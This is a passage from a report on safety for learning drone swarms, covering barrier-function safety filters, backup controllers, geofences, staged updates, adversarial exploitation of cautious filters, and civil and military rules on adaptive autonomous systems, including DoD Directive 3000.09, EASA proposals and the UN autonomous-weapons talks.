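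In the real test, a drone started 3 metres from its target with three obstacles between them, and four of five landings succeeded. With only five attempts, the true success rate could be as low as 34 per cent. The published landing error of 2.25 centimetres and time of 17 seconds are identical to the simulated figures, so it is unclear whether they came from the real flights.

AttentionSwarm builds on this system. A network estimates which obstacles matter most and sets the safety penalties accordingly. AttentionSwarm claims in its summary that control barrier functions formally guarantee safety, but the method treats the constraint as soft, so the policy can break it and incur a penalty. In simulated races, the system scored 100 per cent with one obstacle and 95 per cent with three. The paper reports 15 runs in total, and a success rate of 95 per cent is impossible with 15 or fewer, so the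 score must measure something other than the share of runs completed. The moving obstacle travelled along one axis at constant speed, so it was much easier to avoid than an opponent that reacts.

The evidence from simulation is stronger for DGPPO. In seven tasks, all run with the same settings, nearly all agents stayed safe for the whole episode, and DGPPO performed better than the constrained-learning alternatives. The tests used three training runs per task and 32 starting positions for each. But all the agents ran the same kind of policy, and none tried to cause a crash.

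GCBF+ has the largest set of real flights. Six Crazyflie drones arranged in a circle swapped places with the drones opposite them 32 times without a collision. By the formula used earlier for failure-free flights, the collision rate could still be as high as 9 per cent. In another test, a person moved a drone-sized obstacle around the arena as fast as the drones could fly, and the drones kept clear of it. The person's unpredictable movements made this a harder test than a scripted path, but the person did not try different ways to cause a crash and learn from the results.

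A good experiment also needs a comparison without the filter. *Distributed 3D Leader-Follower Formation Control with Field-of-View Safety via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) reports a flight test in which two drones followed a leader that braked suddenly, and only one follower had its filter switched on. A similar test for adaptive opponents would train one adversary against the drone with its filter and another against the same drone without it, then compare how much training each adversary needed to cause a collision. None of the real flights in the table included an adversary trained against the finished system.

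### Backup controllers, fences and stop commands

When a learned policy becomes unreliable, a simple backup controller can take over and brake to a hover, climb or land. The switch has to happen while the backup can still succeed. A drone flying at 10 metres per second that reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 12 metres to stop, so it has to switch before it gets closer than that to a wall.

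If another drone is flying towards the first at 10 metres per second, it covers 22 metres in the 2.2 seconds the first takes to stop. The backup then has to start when they are at least 34 metres apart, and it relies on the other drone to steer around the hovering aircraft after that. Hovering is reasonable among cooperative drones but useless against one that steers to hit it. Engineers therefore have to test the backup against adversaries as thoroughly as they test the policy it replaces.

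A geofence keeps a drone inside a permitted area. Its boundary does not adapt, so it is one of the easier safeguards to check. Engineers can also express it as a barrier function, where $h$ is the distance to the fence. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), a paper about barrier functions on an F-16 test jet, cites earlier work that used them for high-speed geofencing of racing drones.

Other agents can still exploit the fence, as Gavin and Bronz's pursuers exploited the boundary that confined their evader. An intruder could also wait just outside the fence, where the guards cannot follow. If it pushes a guard against the fence, the guard may have no action that satisfies both the separation and fence conditions. Engineers must decide in advance which condition the guard should then break, and the answer may be different for a fence around an empty field than for one that protects a crowd.

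An operator's stop command is a reliable safeguard only if the radio works and stopping is safe. Cutting a drone's motors 50 metres up, for example, would make it hit the ground at about 30 metres per second if we ignore air resistance. A command to land is gentler but takes longer.

The drone also needs a rule for losing contact. If it lands whenever the radio link fails, a jammer can ground the whole swarm, but if it continues its mission, a jammer can prevent the operator from stopping it. Waiting two seconds before reacting avoids most false alarms from brief interruptions, but a drone flying at 20 metres per second travels 40 metres in that time. Stop commands and lost-contact rules have no effect on an opposing fleet.

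Some designs move these protections out of the software. *Sensor-Driven Mission Synthesis for UAV/UGV Swarms* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) proposes a separate analogue circuit board between each drone's flight controller and its motors. The board limits thrust, reacts to extreme tilting, nearby objects and overheating, and has a manual emergency stop. It also lands the drone or cuts its motors if it loses a radio tone. Each guard can intervene alone. The design is attractive for drones that learn because no change to the policy's weights can switch the guards off.

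A large swarm has many guards that can trip by mistake. If each of six guards on a drone has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of a false trip per flight, a swarm of 50 drones has a 26 per cent chance of at least one false trip per flight. A jammer that blocks the tone could trip every drone at once. Borghoff and colleagues illustrate the design with a coastal-surveillance case study, which is weaker evidence than flight tests with measured failure rates.

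### Releasing and reversing updates

When engineers retrain a policy to keep up with other agents, the new version may remove one weakness and add another. Operators can limit the damage by releasing it in stages:

1. Freeze the new version and test it in simulation against all the stored opponents, including those that earlier versions already handled well. Then train new adversaries against it.
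2. Fly it in a closed area with the teammates, filters and backup controller that it will have in service.
3. Put it on one complete team while the rest of the fleet keeps the old version.
4. Extend it to the other teams if the results stay within limits set beforehand.

The third stage uses a whole team to avoid the mismatched conventions described earlier. The drones should also compare version numbers before take-off, so any drone that missed the update stays on the ground.

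Short stages are likely to miss rare faults. A fault that occurs in 1 per cent of flights has a 74 per cent chance of not appearing in a stage of 30 flights. Longer stages reveal more faults but give opponents more time to adapt. An operator facing a new attack may reasonably accept a shorter trial if the filter, fence and backup controller have not changed.

Retesting is necessary even when the weights stay the same. Choi and colleagues trained DGPPO with four simulated drones and then tested it in a larger space. With four drones in a random layout, 0.04 per cent of the recorded moments were near-collisions. With eight drones crossing between two parallel lines, 9.1 per cent were. A filter based on an older type of barrier function went from zero to 8.8 per cent, while the team's own method stayed at zero in both tests. The team was comparing its own method with two rivals, so independent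 replication would be useful, but the results still show that a safety test for four drones may not apply to eight.

New opponents can also make an old test obsolete. One warning sign is a rise in the intervention rate, the share of time in which the filter overrides the policy. If the rate rises from 2 to 6 per cent in a month without any software change, something around the drones has probably changed, and they now depend on the filter three times as much. Operators who record only collisions would miss this if none had occurred.

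To allow a rollback, each drone keeps its previous weights and returns to them when it crosses a set limit, such as two near-collisions in 100 flights. But other agents may have changed since the previous version was in use. An intruder may have learned to beat it, or teammates may have adapted to the new version. Operators should therefore test the previous version too, against current opponents and with current teammates, before relying on it.

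### How an opponent can exploit caution

Safety filters slow drones down even when all the drones cooperate. In Choi and colleagues' laboratory flights, three drones had to pass through two shared waypoints and land. Drones that had trained with the filter finished in 12.95 seconds. Drones that had trained without it and then flew with it took 25.29 seconds, because the filter kept one drone away from a waypoint and that drone had to make a second approach. In the GCBF+ simulations, more drones failed to reach their goals when traffic was denser, probably because they blocked each other.

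Uncertainty can also make a safeguard less efficient. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) studies drones whose satellite navigation has become unreliable. Its filter gives the policy a worst-case estimate of nearby traffic, so the drones slow down earlier and more often, even when they have enough room. Someone who interferes with satellite navigation could therefore slow the traffic without going near a drone.

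An opponent that learns how a drone's safety filter gives way can use it to push the drone out of position. Suppose a guard hovers at its post and takes full responsibility for the separation condition in the earlier example. An intruder flies straight at it at 3 metres per second. The guard starts to back away when they are 4 metres apart, and from then on the filter makes it retreat faster and faster. After ten seconds, the filter has prevented a collision as intended, but the guard is 27 metres away and has left its post unguarded.

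Two intruders could push a guard towards a fence or a teammate, where its safety conditions conflict. A single intruder could draw two pursuers together until their filters force them apart, and then fly through the gap. The second tactic is an inference from Llanes and colleagues' experiment, in which the pursuers had no separation rule. Adding one might keep the pursuers from colliding but still let the intruder through.

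*Not an Accident* (2026) demonstrates that attackers can exploit existing safety filters for humanoid robots to cause the collisions that the filters should prevent. Because the paper is about humanoids, it does not show how often such attacks would work on drones, but engineers have good reason to treat the filter as something an adversary can attack.

Competitors can exploit caution without intending harm. If one delivery company's drones always give way, another company will earn more if its drones never do, and reinforcement learning will produce this behavior without anyone programming it. The cautious company then has an incentive to weaken its filters. A shared right-of-way rule would remove that incentive if both companies followed it.

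Engineers can look for these weaknesses by training adversaries against the whole system, including its filter and backup controller. They should reward some adversaries for causing collisions and others for causing delays, pushing guards off their posts or triggering emergency landings. If an adversary can move a guard too easily, the operator can reduce the minimum separation or place a second guard behind the first. A smaller separation leaves less room for sensor errors, and a second guard adds another aircraft for the first to avoid.

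## What do current rules require of drones that learn?

An operator can freeze its drones' policies, retest every update and train adversaries against the finished system. Whether the rules require any of this depends on who flies the drones and for what purpose.

The relevant texts also differ in legal force. Laws and treaties bind everyone they cover. A policy, such as a defence ministry's directive, binds the ministry's staff, and the ministry can rewrite it. A proposal binds nobody until a government or agency adopts it. Most of the detailed wording on machine learning in aircraft and weapons is in policies and proposals.

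### Must the behaviour be fixed before approval?

The EU's binding 2019 drone regulation lets people fly low-risk drones without prior authorisation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does not accept autonomous drones in that category, so their operators need an authorisation or a certificate. The regulation has no separate rule for drones that learn.

EASA is drafting rules for AI in aviation. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, deals with AI that assists people and AI that works with them as a team, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). It covers supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in unlabelled data. EASA plans to add reinforcement learning later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on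 AI in aviation*.

The proposal could therefore cover a network that recognises objects in a civil drone's camera images. It would not cover the pursuit and racing policies described earlier, because they were trained with reinforcement learning, even though their weights were fixed before flight.

Online learning is further from approval. EASA's plan for the new rules, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, bases them on its 2024 *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which deals with models that developers train beforehand and freeze at approval. EASA intends to publish another issue of the guidance and widen the technical scope in a phase that runs to 2027, according to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*.

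The US Federal Aviation Administration similarly distinguishes "learned" AI, which finishes learning before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation, in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024). The agency treats them as separate safety problems. The roadmap is a plan and creates no duties for drone makers. Neither it nor EASA's guidance provides a method for assessing several aircraft that adapt to one another.

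The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It neither bans nor mentions learning during use. It requires tests to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's autonomy algorithms on new data. Retraining between missions fits this requirement well.

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention once someone has activated it. Three senior officials must normally approve such a system before formal development and again before fielding. Operator-supervised systems are exempt from this review if they defend staffed installations against sudden or massed attacks and engage objects rather than people. A swarm of interceptors guarding a base against drones could qualify for the exemption, but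 it would still have to pass the directive's tests.

"Operator-supervised" means a person can stop an engagement before it causes unacceptable damage. This may be hard when the last stage of an interception takes only a few seconds.

The directive may soon change. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed the January 2023 version as the latest. On 5 June, a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version had appeared by the end of the month, according to RTVI's summary of a Washington Post report. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a rapid update could put American and allied personnel at risk, and asked how the department would reduce the risks if it shortened testing.

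British policy explicitly covers systems that learn. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) commits the Ministry of Defence to regularly reviewing and testing the reliability of its AI systems, particularly as they learn or enter new settings. It also opposes weapons that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their life. In 2024 the ministry added JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that its staff must follow. A British drone could in principle keep learning under this policy, but the ministry would have to show that it remained reliable.

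### What counts as a change that needs new tests?

Directive 3000.09 requires confidence that a weapon will work as expected "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testers must also analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". These requirements cover two of the main problems with co-trained drones, but the directive does not specify how thorough the testing must be. One team could fly a few scripted manoeuvres against a drone, another could train a hundred new adversaries against it, and both could claim to have tested countermeasures.

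After the first operational tests, the directive requires testers to show that further changes to the system have not weakened critical safety features, and to look for new operating states. It defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system", which is broad enough to include a neural network's memory. Testing would never end if every new memory value counted as a new state, but if none did, a drone could become dangerous after, say, its fifth encounter with an intruder without triggering a test.

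A variant of an approved weapon needs a new senior review if it differs so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Relevant differences include those in its algorithms, its targets and the countermeasures the department expects from adversaries. The table applies these rules to changes discussed earlier. Its answers are interpretations, since the directive does not discuss these cases. The last column covers only weapons that are subject to senior review.

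| What changes | More testing? | New senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers load a retrained policy | Yes | If it falls outside the earlier approval |
| A drone updates its own weights in flight | Yes, on a strict reading | Unclear |
| A drone's memory changes but its weights do not | If this counts as a new operating state | Unlikely |
| Intruders adopt a new manoeuvre | If monitoring shows a need | Unclear if the weapon itself is unmodified |
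| Another manufacturer updates a teammate | If monitoring shows a need | Unclear if the weapon itself is unmodified |

Under a strict reading, the testing rule makes online learning almost impossible, because nobody can test new weights in the seconds before a drone uses them. Under a looser reading, the department could approve the learning rule once and treat later updates as part of the approved design. This would allow online learning but leave the resulting behaviour largely untested.

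The row on new manoeuvres matters most for fixed policies. The directive deals with such changes by requiring monitoring to identify when changes in the operating environment call for more tests, which is sensible but depends on someone doing the monitoring.

Military AI systems may not always be monitored after deployment. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office reported on ten military AI projects, and three of the ten officials it surveyed did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their deployed systems. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that some projects were at an early stage. The projects also included surveillance and planning tools, so the survey is only weak evidence about drones.

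Another American policy bars the armed services from repeating a safety review of a counter-drone weapon for the same system, configuration and use "unless a material change creates a new risk", according to a Pentagon release reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. The release doesn't specify whether a new tactic by intruders counts as a material change. In *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, Vincent (2026) reports a correction to what appears to be the same policy memo, so the wording may have changed.

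The practical reasons for this policy are that a base without working interceptors is also at risk and that repeating an identical review adds little. But "the same configuration" is hard to define for a learning drone. Two drones with the same hardware and software version may have different weights after a month of flying.

Treaty law raises the same question. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires member states to check whether a new weapon would be unlawful. The United Kingdom is bound by the protocol. The United States has not joined it but requires legal reviews under its own policy. Article 36 does not specify when a modified weapon becomes a new one, so it does not settle whether a weight update requires another review.

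The EU AI Act, which is binding law, is clearer about some civil systems. If a high-risk system continues to learn, its provider can describe the planned changes in advance so that they don't trigger a new assessment. But only a few articles of the Act apply to drones covered by EU aviation law, and this provision is not one of them. It would also be hard to apply to a drone that learns from opponents. The manufacturer can limit the size of each update in advance, but the direction of the update depends partly on what intruders do, such as feinting from the left.

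The Act excludes AI systems placed on the market or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on a system's purpose rather than its design. If an army's interceptor swarm later protected a stadium for the police, the Act could apply to it, although the swarm would not automatically count as high-risk.

### Who answers for behaviour nobody foresaw?

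In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's rules for small civilian drones make the remote pilot in command directly responsible for the flight, and one person may not fly several drones at once without a waiver. An injured person can therefore hold the pilot to account, but the pilot may have had no way to predict what a learned policy would do.

The EU's 2024 product liability directive shifts more of the burden to manufacturers. When courts decide whether a product was defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after sale. The directive applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It provides compensation to people for injury and damage to private property, so it would not settle every dispute between two drone companies.

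Directive 3000.09 requires the people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon to use appropriate care and follow the law of war. The department's personnel remain responsible for its AI. The directive doesn't divide this responsibility among the engineer who chose the reward, the official who approved the tests and the commander who launched the swarm.

Its definition of "failure" includes failures caused by enemy countermeasures and unanticipated situations. If an intruder lures two interceptors into a crowd, the developers cannot excuse this by blaming the enemy, because they had a duty to reduce such failures to an acceptable level.

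A state is also responsible under international law for unlawful acts by its armed forces. Convicting an individual of a war crime is harder, because prosecutors usually have to prove intent or knowledge, which is difficult when nobody expected the drones' manoeuvre.

People may also have less control in future. American targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical decisions.

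### Should the law ban unpredictable weapons?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people. It also wants limits on other autonomous weapons. Its 2021 position defines unpredictable weapons as those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The ICRC has singled out learning during use as a further source of unpredictability, because the weapon can change after its users have assessed it.

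The word "effects" matters because a ban on unpredictable effects would still allow useful tactics that a ban on unpredictable movements would rule out. For example, a drone playing an equilibrium strategy may have to break left or right at random. Nobody can predict its next turn, but engineers may still be able to predict that it will stay inside a geofence and attack only one kind of target. Online learning is harder to defend under either ban because the range of possible effects may change.

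States that oppose new prohibitions argue that existing law already governs warfare. Olivia Le Poidevin of Reuters reported that Russia, India and Turkey support the American position. The United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva*. Existing law forbids indiscriminate attacks, whatever software a weapon runs, but it does not specify how a state should verify that a weapon is still discriminate after its control policy has changed.

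The disagreement has shaped the UN talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on a non-binding text. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the text describes lethal autonomous weapons, affirms that complying with international law requires human judgement and control, and restricts systems that cannot comply.

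An earlier draft required more. Human Rights Watch's statement from the last day of the session, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), urged states to keep provisions that would make these weapons "predictable, reliable, traceable, and explainable". According to the Washington Post's sources, as relayed in UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, American and Russian diplomats then had the requirements for predictable and reliable operation removed, along with one for a person to verify targets chosen by AI. The requirements for predictability and reliability would have applied most directly to drones that learn in use.

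The convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended on 21 November 2026, gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). It did not authorise treaty negotiations. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement", while the ICRC called it a missed opportunity.

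About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 member states can block a decision. A binding treaty is still possible, but any rule on learning would need the agreement of the states that resisted requiring predictability.

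### What the rules leave out

These texts mostly treat an adaptive opponent as a condition that one drone or weapon must withstand. They don't regulate the combined behaviour of systems that keep adapting to each other.

Drones from two delivery companies could share a corridor while following opposite passing conventions, even if each fleet had passed its own tests. American law forbids flying close enough to another aircraft to create a collision hazard, but it does not require the companies to test their policies together beforehand or to warn each other when an update changes how their drones give way.

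Military testing has a similar gap. Directive 3000.09 requires testing against adaptive adversaries, but a test range cannot include the real opposing fleet, and that fleet's owner has no duty to reveal how it learns. None of the main points Human Rights Watch lists from the September text covers autonomous fleets that provoke each other. The states involved would not have to agree on a signal to withdraw or a way to halt both fleets.

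Responsibility is also harder to assign when both fleets adapt. After a collision, each operator might show that its drones had behaved safely in every test and became dangerous only after the other fleet changed. Both accounts could be true, and the rules include no method for dividing the blame. They also don't specifically require operators to record every change in a policy's weights, and without those records investigators may be unable to determine which fleet changed first.
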